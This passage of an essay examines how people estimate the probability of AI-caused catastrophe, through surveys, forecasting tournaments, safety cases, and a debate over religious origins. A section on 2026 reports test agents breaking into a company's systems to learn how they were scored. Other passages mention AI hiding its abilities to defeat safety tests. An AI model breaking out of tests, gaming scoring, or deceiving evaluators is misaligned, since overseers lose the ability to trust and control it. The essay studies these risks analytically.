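The bias may be worse in surveys than in one person's careful analysis. The AI researcher Erik Jenner, commenting on an online analysis that had multiplied survey answers together, pointed out that many respondents give answers near 50% because anything else feels overconfident. If every answer is 50%, six steps that must all happen give a total probability of 1.6%, while six independent routes to disaster, any one of which is enough, give 98.4%.

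Carlsmith tested his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, about the same as before. He also reworded the premises in terms of things going well, and again put the risk at about 5%. These checks are some evidence that his result didn't depend on the number of steps, but he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that a short argument can hide necessary steps. The objection gives a reason to distrust low probabilities obtained by multiplying many premises, but it doesn't show how much higher the true figure is.

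### Surveys that depend on the question

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,778 replies, about 15% of the people it had invited. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about catastrophe:

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
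| The chance that this happens within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but the wording of the last one probably brought a particular disaster to mind and made it seem more likely.

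The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. The low response rate makes all the figures harder to interpret, since researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, or those who find such questions silly may have ignored them.

People who quote these surveys often leave out the wording of the questions. In 2023, Tegmark's *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* compared the world's response to AI with a refusal to deflect an approaching asteroid, and cited the finding that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. That finding came from an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2022, in which the median answer was also 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the general question. Both questions covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

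### Experts against forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something more ambitious in 2022. It brought AI experts and other specialists together with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. They spent months estimating risks and trying to change one another's minds. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider this the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its kind, and report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

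| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The upper-quartile estimate among AI experts was more than 100 times the lower-quartile estimate among superforecasters. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

The institute later organized a longer discussion between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't. The two groups' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by about 20 percentage points. The participants looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The expected effect of one of the best questions they found was to narrow the gap by only about one point.

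In *Why They Disagree* (September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

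One host chose all of these guests, so the study cannot show how common each view is among experts. But if opponents already agree on most of the facts, more facts of the same kind are unlikely to bring their probability estimates closer together.

### Betting, scoring and the rationalists

The habit of assigning a probability to AI catastrophe comes from the study of comets, bombs and reactors, and also from people who wanted to reward accurate predictions.

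In 1990 Robin Hanson, who later became an economist, proposed that people bet on scientific questions, so that the price of a bet would show what informed people believed. He published a version of the idea in the Extropians' magazine and took part in their mailing list, where Yudkowsky later asked about igniting the atmosphere. Such a prediction market would not work for human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings and the price would therefore stay too low however worried people were.

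Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it, then moved his essays to LessWrong, a site he founded in 2009. Its members try to reason more accurately and often call themselves rationalists. They state beliefs as percentages, offer bets, and revise their figures in public. The term "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster, came from this community.

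The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave such habits a scientific test. In tournaments that began in 2011, thousands of volunteers forecast world events for an American intelligence research agency. Researchers scored them with a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier had devised in 1950 for weather forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over hundreds of questions, average scores depend less on luck and more on skill. The best forecasters continued to do well from one year to the next, and they became the superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute later asked about extinction.

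This source has some links to the older sciences of catastrophe. Jason Matheny, who had calculated the value of deflecting asteroids, set up the forecasting programme at the intelligence agency. Yudkowsky took much of his approach to probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who measured evidence in decibels and drew on Good's work. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, in which experts give estimates, see what the others think and revise their own. An early study used it to estimate how many atomic bombs would cripple American arms production. The later panels on AI work in a similar way, though the resemblance alone doesn't show that their organisers copied RAND.

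Carlsmith's estimate resembles a forecaster's more than an engineer's. He calls his numbers credences, worries that his premises are too vague for a prediction market, and discusses Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy. Ord took the list of hazards in his table and some of their probabilities from the natural sciences, but his probability for AI is a degree of belief.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

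Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They say that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

Nobody has a record of similar machines from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. People have compared AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can show whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

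Asteroids have been treated as an exception among existential risks because researchers can reliably estimate both how often large impacts happen and how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. The closest equivalent for AI is a forecast of when it will match humans, which assumes that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, the forecast estimates only when such AI would arrive, not whether people would stay in control of it.

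They think a probability based only on the forecaster's own judgement, without a record or a model, is a guess. A forecaster's track record on elections would not show that their guess about AI is any good.

They add a mathematical argument against relying on records. Imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never answers below 1%. If $\varepsilon$ is that 1% floor, the first forecaster's average advantage under a common scoring rule is only about $\varepsilon^2$, or 1 in 10,000, which luck easily hides. Telling the two apart would take roughly

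$$N \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 100 \text{ million forecasts}$$

This overstates the difficulty, because it assumes that the two people answer different questions, most of them about ordinary events. A test using only rare events would work much faster. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events whose actual chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, about ten of the events should happen, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. Researchers can therefore identify a person who exaggerates rare risks. It is much harder to find out whether that person would exaggerate the risk from AI in the same way, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on that point.

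They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes existential risk seriously. A few elections would reveal an election forecaster's consistent bias, but there are no comparable results for checking extinction forecasts.

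### Replies

In *AI Reference Classes*, a research document for Open Philanthropy, Zachary Freitas-Groff (2023) used past cases to estimate what share of species die out when a much more capable one appears. The evidence included large animals that vanished soon after humans reached their lands and island birds wiped out by invading mammals. The share of species lost ranged from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. That average is close to several of the estimates for AI, but the range shows how much the result depends on the choice of comparison. Unlike humans with AI, those animals also had no part in designing the newcomers.

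The blogger Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. They object only to basing public policy on these estimates of AI catastrophe.

A government that decides whether to fund a policy against extinction is implicitly judging the risk, even if it refuses to name a number. If extinction would cost $600 trillion, as Posner assumed, a $1 billion policy that removes a tenth of the risk is worth its price whenever the risk is above 1 in 60,000. A government that rejects the policy must think the risk is lower than that, doubt that the policy would work, or value the future less than Posner did. Carlsmith similarly writes that people's actions express bets about the future even if they never make a forecast.

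Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They prefer policies that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is fair, because deep uncertainty undermines confident claims in either direction.

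Another reader pointed out that AI forecasts lack a clear baseline, a problem few forecasters address. The chance of an asteroid impact can be defined as the chance if nobody intervenes, but this doesn't work for AI because the people who create the danger are also trying to make their products do what users want. An estimate of 10% could mean 10% if companies carry on as they are, or 10% after governments have done their best, and these would call for different policies.

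In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement signed by many leading AI researchers and company heads. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement puts AI on the same scale as nuclear weapons, as Ord's table does, but like the Russell-Einstein Manifesto it gives no odds. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement, but they prefer its bluntness to what they see as fears presented as percentages.

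### What the incidents of 2026 add

There was no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes when *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) compared the available evidence with claims like Carlsmith's. Carlsmith had expected early, containable failures, which he called warning shots, before any disaster. His examples included AI agents breaking out of closed environments or getting unauthorised access to resources.

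In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. The attack fits Carlsmith's description of a warning shot, although the agents' apparent aim was much narrower than power over people.

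Such incidents weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that little evidence could change anyone's mind. Developers can now count how often agents break the limits of a test and see whether the rate falls as safeguards improve. But these counts cover only the first steps towards catastrophe, and cannot establish how likely a breakout is to lead to humanity's permanent defeat. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly argues that there are too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe current systems, not the future ones that people fear.

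The evidence could also raise or lower Carlsmith's total. Suppose breakouts are three times as likely if his third premise is true as if it is false. The probability of that premise then rises from 40% to 67%, and the total rises from about 5% to 8.6% if his other 2021 figures stay the same. But he doubted the fourth premise partly because warning shots would prompt people to act. If better safeguards reduced the probability of that premise from 65% to 40%, the total would fall back to 5.3%. Someone who had expected breakouts whether or not AI is hard to control would not change the probability of the third premise.

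Carlsmith was not confident that people would respond well. He compared the problem with climate change, which scientists largely agreed on in the 1980s and governments have still not solved. He also expected more capable systems to produce fewer visible failures, because they would be better at predicting which ones people would notice. Fewer incidents could therefore mean that AI is safer or that it is better at hiding its behaviour.

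### Fault trees and safety cases for AI

Some researchers want to assess AI systems the way nuclear engineers assess reactors. The engineers estimate how often a particular reactor will fail, rather than the chance that nuclear power will end civilisation.

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum's work is one of the clearest cases of a method from nuclear risk research being applied to AI. In 2013 they and a colleague used a fault tree to study how a false alarm could start a nuclear war. A few years later Barrett and Baum drew one for a catastrophe caused by the kind of self-improving AI that Good had described. The tree shows which combinations of events would lead to disaster and where people could intervene. Because there are no records of past failures to base it on, it is more useful for finding missing safeguards than for calculating a total probability.

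In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a fuller version of the reactor engineers' method. Assessors examine a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm in the wider world. They then place each path in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. When data are poor, bands avoid the false precision of exact figures, but they are harder to multiply, because two assessors who choose neighbouring bands at each of five steps can reach very different overall estimates.

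American regulators aim to keep the chance of core damage below about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. No regulator has set an equivalent limit for losing control of AI. Engels, Baek and colleagues suggested the name "Compton constant" for the probability of losing control of AI in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They call the Compton story apocryphal and give his odds as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Buck's article.

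A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases from operators of nuclear plants, and they extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. The operator has to argue that the system is safe, so a regulator can reject a weak case without proving that an accident is likely.

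In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described the main arguments a developer could make about an advanced AI:

- it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe;
- it is capable enough, but outside controls would stop it;
- it would behave well even if it could cause harm;
- other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe.

The first argument depends mostly on tests, and developers can already make it for weak systems. The others become more important as systems improve, and they are harder to support.

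As with the collider reports, several independent arguments are much stronger than one. If each of three has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1%. But they may share a weakness. Carlsmith warned that a deceptive AI could perform well even on tests for deception. A system that hid its abilities could look too weak to cause harm, easy to control and trustworthy all at once. If there is a 5% chance of this, and it would defeat all three arguments, the chance that they all fail rises to about 5.1%.

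## The case for religious descent, set against the record

AI researchers got fault trees and safety cases from nuclear engineers. Several scholars think the researchers' more basic expectation, that a technology will soon end or transform the world, came from religion.

### Technology as a way back to Eden

The historian David Noble made the broadest version of this case in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He argued that religious hopes had driven Western technology for about a thousand years. In the Middle Ages some Christians came to believe that practical inventions could help people regain the perfection Adam had lost in Eden, and could prepare the world for Christ's thousand-year reign. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that humans had lost both their innocence and their power over nature in the Fall. He thought faith could partly restore their innocence and the arts and sciences could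 partly restore their power. Noble traced this hope through atomic weapons, space flight and genetic engineering to AI.

Noble's best evidence is that people like Bacon stated their religious aims openly. Such statements are harder to find among recent engineers. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, cites Noble and suggests a reason in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), writing that the sacred elements of Western technology have been camouflaged in recent years. He may be right, but then the theory is very hard to test. If engineers can hide religious motives even from themselves, a lack of religious language in their papers and letters is no longer evidence against the theory.

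Noble also set out to explain why people build machines. Someone who hopes for paradise has a reason to work on AI, but no obvious reason to calculate the odds that AI will kill everyone.

### Geraci's Apocalyptic AI

Geraci's own theory is mainly about two authors, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: believers felt alienated in a world where evil seemed to be winning, longed for a heavenly new world, and expected to live there in purified bodies.

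Moravec and Kurzweil's books have a counterpart for each. Both men are frustrated that human bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and Moravec considered the loss of knowledge the worst part of death. They expect machines to surpass human intelligence soon and to create a virtual world, where people will live forever as software after copying their minds into computers, or "uploading". They also expect computers to bring back the dead by simulating them closely enough. Eventually, they predict, intelligent machines will spread through the universe and turn its matter into one enormous thinking computer.

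The resemblance is very close, and some of it is explicit. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world, for his book, which is also called *Apocalyptic AI*.

Geraci's evidence shows the spread of these hopes better than their origins. In a survey he ran, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one book of this kind, though he recruited them partly through a hobby website, whose readers may be unusually keen. At Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many roboticists told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Geraci reports that almost all these authors reject the Jewish and Christian God, and he concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading from studying ancient Christianity.

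Other scholars make similar claims about transhumanism as a whole. Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) describes it as giving technology religious significance. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, calls it Christian ideology surviving in secular and scientific form. But transhumanists can also influence Christians. James Hughes, who directed a transhumanist institute, observed that apocalyptic Christians had begun to include human enhancement in their accounts of the End Times. Some similarities between the two groups today therefore exist because Christians copied transhumanists.

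A bigger problem with using Geraci's theory to explain fears of extinction is that he sees apocalyptic believers as fundamentally optimistic, a point he stresses in a later book, excerpted as *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*. He doesn't consider Hollywood's disaster films apocalyptic, because they show the end of the world without the better one that follows. By that standard, Ord's 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe isn't apocalyptic either, though Moravec's paradise is.

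An essay published by the Social Science Research Council tries to connect the two by pointing out that in some stories about AI, as in many religious texts, a period of chaos has to come before the new Eden. This pattern fits people who expect a painful transition well, but not someone who fears that AI will kill everyone, since nobody would survive to see what came after the chaos.

### The movements around AGI

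The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. In a 2024 paper, they argued that these movements help drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Torres wrote in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that transhumanism is the backbone of the bundle, though companies such as Microsoft and Google also want profits.

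Gebru and Torres look at who belongs to these movements and who funds them, which is better evidence of influence than a shared storyline. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their claim that the AI utopia and the AI apocalypse are two sides of the same coin. But they trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to Anglo-American eugenics rather than Christianity, according to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded.

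The biologist Julian Huxley fits both accounts. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was a leading eugenicist. He had also written *Religion without Revelation*, and wrote the introduction to the English edition of a work by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who thought evolution was moving towards union with God. It is less clear how much the Extropians of the 1990s took from Huxley.

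In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes the seven beliefs as only loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. A person can donate to malaria charities as an effective altruist without wanting to live for ever as software. The label is more useful for finding links between people than for predicting what any one of them believes.

### What proof of descent requires

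Philosophers had already argued about a similar claim. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith proposed that the modern idea of progress is Christian hope in secular form. Ancient writers had generally seen history as a cycle of growth and decline. Jews and Christians gave it a single direction, from the creation to the Last Judgement. Löwith thought that philosophers such as Hegel and Marx kept the direction and the promise of fulfilment, but moved that fulfilment from the next world to this one.

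Hans Blumenberg disagreed. Robert Wallace explains two of his objections in the introduction to his 1983 translation of Blumenberg's *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*. First, Christians expected God to end history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect the future to develop out of what people already do. Second, for most of Christian history people feared the final events more than they hoped for them, so it is hard to see how their attitude could have turned into confidence.

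Blumenberg also offered a different origin for the idea of progress. In the seventeenth century, scientists found that they could go beyond Aristotle by working together over generations with a shared method. Writers and artists of the same period decided that new works could equal the ancient ones. Later thinkers extended the idea to technology and society, and then to history as a whole.

The word "secularisation" originally meant the transfer of church property to secular owners. Torbidoni (2020), in *Secularization, a valid category?*, sets out three things that Blumenberg thought anyone who used the term for ideas had to show:

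- the same thing exists before and after the transfer;
- it belonged to the church first;
- somebody outside the church took it.

Moravec's hope of bringing back the dead by computer meets these conditions only in part. The dead would live again, as Christians expect, but a program, rather than God, would revive them, and nobody would judge them. The hope of escaping death is much older than Christianity. Beard and Torres find transhumanist themes in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, from about 2000 BCE. To show that Moravec took the idea from Christianity, a historian would want a letter, his own account of a religious upbringing, or a book he cited.

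Löwith answered that such conditions make sense for property but not for ideas. He wrote that to secularise a hope is simply to move it from another world into this one. Torbidoni agrees with him and thinks Blumenberg attacked a claim Löwith never made, that an unchanging substance passed from the church to modern philosophers. By Löwith's looser standard, Moravec's paradise is plainly secularised religion, but a forecast of extinction still isn't, because it promises no fulfilment in either world.

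Blumenberg's objection about fear is a problem for Löwith, who wanted to explain confidence in progress, but it could help critics who trace fears about AI to religion. If Christians mostly dreaded the end of the world, their dread may have persisted after the belief faded. However, they dreaded being condemned, which requires a judge and somebody left to punish, and extinction involves neither.

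Blumenberg had his own explanation for why religious and modern ideas can look so alike. Christianity had offered answers to very large questions, including where history is going. When people stopped accepting those answers, they kept asking the questions, and new ideas replaced the old answers, a process he called "reoccupation". On this view, AI forecasts could play the part in people's lives that sermons on the Last Judgement once did, even if no forecaster had borrowed anything from a sermon.

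Blumenberg made a related point about politics in reply to theorists who claimed that the all-powerful God had become the all-powerful lawgiver. He said that writers who defended kings by comparing them with God had only drawn an analogy, and that "analogies, after all, are precisely not transformations" (quoted on the blog Waggish, 2009).

Blumenberg's history of the period is also open to dispute. According to Weidner (2019), in *Transitions, Thresholds, Traditions*, he replaced the story of secularised Christianity with an equally far-reaching one, in which Christian eschatology had already collapsed in the religion's early years. Gordon (2019), in *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, wants to build on Blumenberg's work without repeating his errors. But the demand for evidence that something passed from one group to another doesn't depend on Blumenberg's account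 of the period.

### Who read and worked with whom

Much of that evidence exists for the scientific origins. Bostrom cited the research on asteroids and colliders, and Barrett and Baum drew a fault tree for nuclear war before drawing one for AI.

The religious ancestry also has at least one documented case. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to raise all the dead. The future rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky studied as a teenager in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked. Moynihan credits both men with realising, in the 1890s, that humans could survive in the long term only by leaving the Earth. Fedorov's writings combined a Christian hope with a concern about extinction, and he knew a younger man who developed the engineering. The "cosmism" in Gebru and Torres's acronym takes its name from this Russian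 movement. But Moynihan reports no odds of extinction from either man, and the route from them to the Californian mailing lists of the 1990s is uncertain.

Several people who shaped arguments about AI risk also appear in Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI. He counts Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, among the authors who support Moravec and Kurzweil, and notes that Minsky helped direct transhumanist organisations. Moynihan records that in 2000 Minsky suggested that an AI told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, might convert all the matter in the solar system into computers and unintentionally exterminate humanity. Bostrom used a similar example in his 2002 paper.

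In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the "singularity". Most of its contributors were sceptical, but Geraci names two, Vernor Vinge and Robin Hanson, whose essays advanced what he calls faith in it. Vinge, who had spread Good's argument, and Hanson, who had spread the idea of betting on scientific questions, therefore shared at least some of the hopes that Geraci considers religious.

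This overlap is good evidence that transhumanist hopes and arguments about AI risk developed together. It is weaker evidence that the arguments descend from religion, because that also requires a link between transhumanism and Christianity. Apart from figures such as Fedorov, the case for that link depends mostly on resemblance.

Funding is a poor guide to whether these arguments have religious or scientific origins. Kurzweil's Singularity University opened at a NASA research park with money from Google, and NASA also paid for telescopes to find asteroids.

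### Fated ends and avoidable ones

The second way to compare the two ancestries is to look at what each kind of writer expects to happen:

| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil | Ord and Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it certain? | yes, God has planned it | yes, technical progress makes it inevitable | no, they give odds |
| What causes it? | God defeats evil | machines surpass people | people lose control of AI, among other causes |
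| Who comes through it? | the righteous | people who upload their minds | perhaps nobody |
| What follows? | a new world without evil | immortal life in a virtual world | extinction, or a permanent loss of human power |
| What should people do? | keep their faith | help it along | prevent it |

Moravec and Kurzweil resemble the apocalypses on nearly every row, while Ord and Carlsmith differ from the apocalypses on all five. The division would be less clear if the comparison included other authors, because some combine the two patterns.

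Yudkowsky is the clearest example. Beard and Torres place him in singularitarianism, an optimistic branch of transhumanism whose followers thought the singularity would be good and wanted to help bring it about. Yet in 2001 he was searching for the Los Alamos report on igniting the atmosphere. He later became far more pessimistic, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has described a choice between extinction and a permanent utopia, which resembles the choice between hell and heaven, except that everyone would share the same fate.

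The "if" in the title still separates the prediction from prophecy, because people can avoid the outcome by not building the machine, which is what Yudkowsky wants. The near-certainty about what happens if they do build it is closer to prophecy. To fall to even odds, someone who puts the chance of doom at 99% needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not, or 20 decibans on Good's scale. Someone at 99.9999% needs 60 decibans. A person who treats such a belief as a probability and follows Bayes's rule perfectly may still never meet enough evidence to change their mind.

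Torres argues in Truthdig that "doomers", who expect AI to kill everyone, and "accelerationists", who want to build it faster, share a worldview. The argument fits Yudkowsky, who has been close to both positions, but not Wiener, who took his images from magic and Jewish legend rather than from hopes of a posthuman future.

### Biblical words for secular dangers

Some of the case for religious descent depends on vocabulary. In *Man and Metals* (1932), T. A. Rickard warned that civilisation might destroy itself with metal weapons. In a single passage he mentioned the Gadarene swine, Daniel, Belshazzar and Nineveh, and adapted the biblical line about those who live by the sword. But the danger he described was industrial war, and he left open whether people would change course. His readers knew the Bible, so biblical references let him make a secular point quickly.

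Bleich and Star (2024), in *How 'apocalypse' became a secular as well as religious idea*, collected articles that used "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic" in three leading American newspapers from 1980 to 2023, and removed those about religion or entertainment. That left 9,380 articles that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. Nuclear war dominated until the Cold War ended. Climate change led in the 2000s and 2010s, and COVID-19 then caused a surge of articles about disease. AI hardly appeared before 2016, but by 2023 it appeared in more of these articles than nuclear weapons did.

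The journalists' use of the word followed events in the news, as one would expect if they meant a very large disaster. Bleich and Star also found that secular uses rarely include redemption. The Greek word had changed its meaning before. Plato used the verb for a patient uncovering his body for a doctor to examine, but that isn't evidence that the Book of Revelation descends from medicine.

### Soviet and Japanese scientists

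If estimates of catastrophe depended on a Christian view of history, they might not have appealed to scientists from other cultures.

Soviet scientists took up nuclear dangers early. In 1954 Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, and several colleagues warned in a draft article that a war with hydrogen bombs could end all life on Earth. The leadership did not publish the article, which the historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb*. Thirty years later, Soviet climate modellers were among the first to simulate a nuclear winter.

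This is weak evidence against religious descent, because although the Soviet Union was officially atheist, most of it had been Christian for centuries. Moynihan credits the first speculation about humanity deliberately destroying itself to Prince Vladimir Odoevsky, who was writing in Russia in 1844. Löwith also considered Marxism a secular form of the biblical story, with an earthly paradise at the end. If he was right, Soviet Marxists were under Christian influence too.

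Japan is a better test, since few of its people have ever been Christian. The Japan Spaceguard Association has used telescopes at Bisei, in western Japan, to look for dangerous asteroids since around 2000, and the country's space agency has brought back samples from two asteroids. Japanese scientists did not need to believe in the Last Judgement to do this work.

Geraci found a very different attitude to intelligent machines in Japan. In Shinto, natural and man-made objects can have *kami*, or spiritual power. When Japanese factories brought in their first robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood, though he also said nobody could be sure a robot would ever be conscious. Geraci argues that such traditions made people more willing to welcome robots into public life, and that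 they offer an alternative to Moravec's and Kurzweil's story.

If Geraci is right, methods for measuring asteroids spread to Japan more easily than the hope of uploading minds did. That somewhat supports separating the scientific parts of the argument from the religious ones. But he calls the research on Japan a tentative first step and says that nothing comparable exists for India. Japanese astronomers also belong to the same international profession as American ones, so their work isn't an independent discovery.

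A method's spread is also weak evidence about its origin. Pope Gregory XIII reformed the calendar in 1582 to keep Easter in its proper season. Japan adopted his calendar in 1873, although it did not observe Easter. The calendar's use in Japan does not change its Christian origin, and a method for estimating risk could likewise have a religious origin and still be used by secular people.

The scientific ancestry was never purely Western either. Around 1100, the Persian theologian al-Ghazali began to judge whether something was possible by its logical coherence, not by whether anyone had experienced it. Moynihan considers this crucial to all later thought about unprecedented risks. Al-Ghazali was another religious thinker who contributed, but his contribution concerned logic, not the end of the world.

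### A new doom every generation

Ben Landau-Taylor makes a different objection, one that does not depend on religion. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), he argues that modern societies have a constant demand for stories in which technology destroys them. In his account, intellectuals first describe a danger that would be fatal in its most extreme form. Some of them then argue, on looser grounds, that the extreme form could arrive within a decade or two. Journalists, activists and novelists drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the argument.

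He rejects a religious origin for the pattern. Christian movements that expected the end of the world affected their followers in similar ways, he writes, but they expected Christ to bring a utopia. His dates also count against religious descent. He finds that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began only after the First World War, not during the Industrial Revolution or in the decades after 1860, when trains and electric light changed daily life. If Christian habits of thought were enough to produce this fear, it should have appeared sooner, when more Europeans were devout. Blumenberg's idea of reoccupation fits the timing better, since on that account new stories about the end spread as the old ones lose influence.

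Some of the forecasts Landau-Taylor describes were clearly wrong. In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin expected bombers to wipe out European civilisation in the next war. In 1968 Paul Ehrlich, who later worked on nuclear winter with Sagan, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve because of overpopulation.

Other hazards were real, and people reduced them. Landau-Taylor himself says that wealthy countries required factories to clean up their waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chlorofluorocarbons in products such as spray cans and refrigerators with chemicals that spare the ozone layer. Chemists warned about these gases in 1974, other scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production. Paul Crutzen, who drew attention to smoke from nuclear war, shared a Nobel Prize for his work on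 ozone. The ozone warning was not a failed prophecy, because people limited the damage by acting on it.

To use past alarms as a base rate, one has to sort them into those that were mistaken and those that people acted on in time. Even if all of them were mistaken, there are too few to settle much. Landau-Taylor discusses about six before AI: interwar weapons, nuclear war, overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and climate change. If every possible rate of true alarms is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next one is true after $n$ false ones is

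$$\frac{1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{6+2} = \frac{1}{8}$$

or about 12%, slightly above Ord's estimate for AI. A more sceptical prior would give a much lower figure.

An observer selection effect also distorts the count, since nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. This does not excuse Ehrlich's failed predictions of famines, which many people would have survived.

In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci uses a similar argument against the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil. He asks why anyone should believe their vision when no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. Moravec and Kurzweil answer by pointing to the record of computing, which groups them with engineers who extrapolated a trend instead of prophets who announced the end. Both groupings are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to believe the two men.

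Landau-Taylor accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time, and he recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits. He does not claim that the pattern proves any particular warning false. His argument is better at explaining why a frightening forecast becomes popular than at showing whether it is correct.

### Two ancestries in one calculation

The religious and scientific explanations can both be right if they apply to different parts of the argument. In an expected-loss calculation, the probability can come from scientific methods and the size of the loss from transhumanist hopes.

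Suppose a policy would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. The number of lives it can expect to save depends on who counts:

| People who would be lost | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion alive today | 8 |
| Sagan's 500 trillion | 500,000 |
| Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people in a single century | 10²⁹ |

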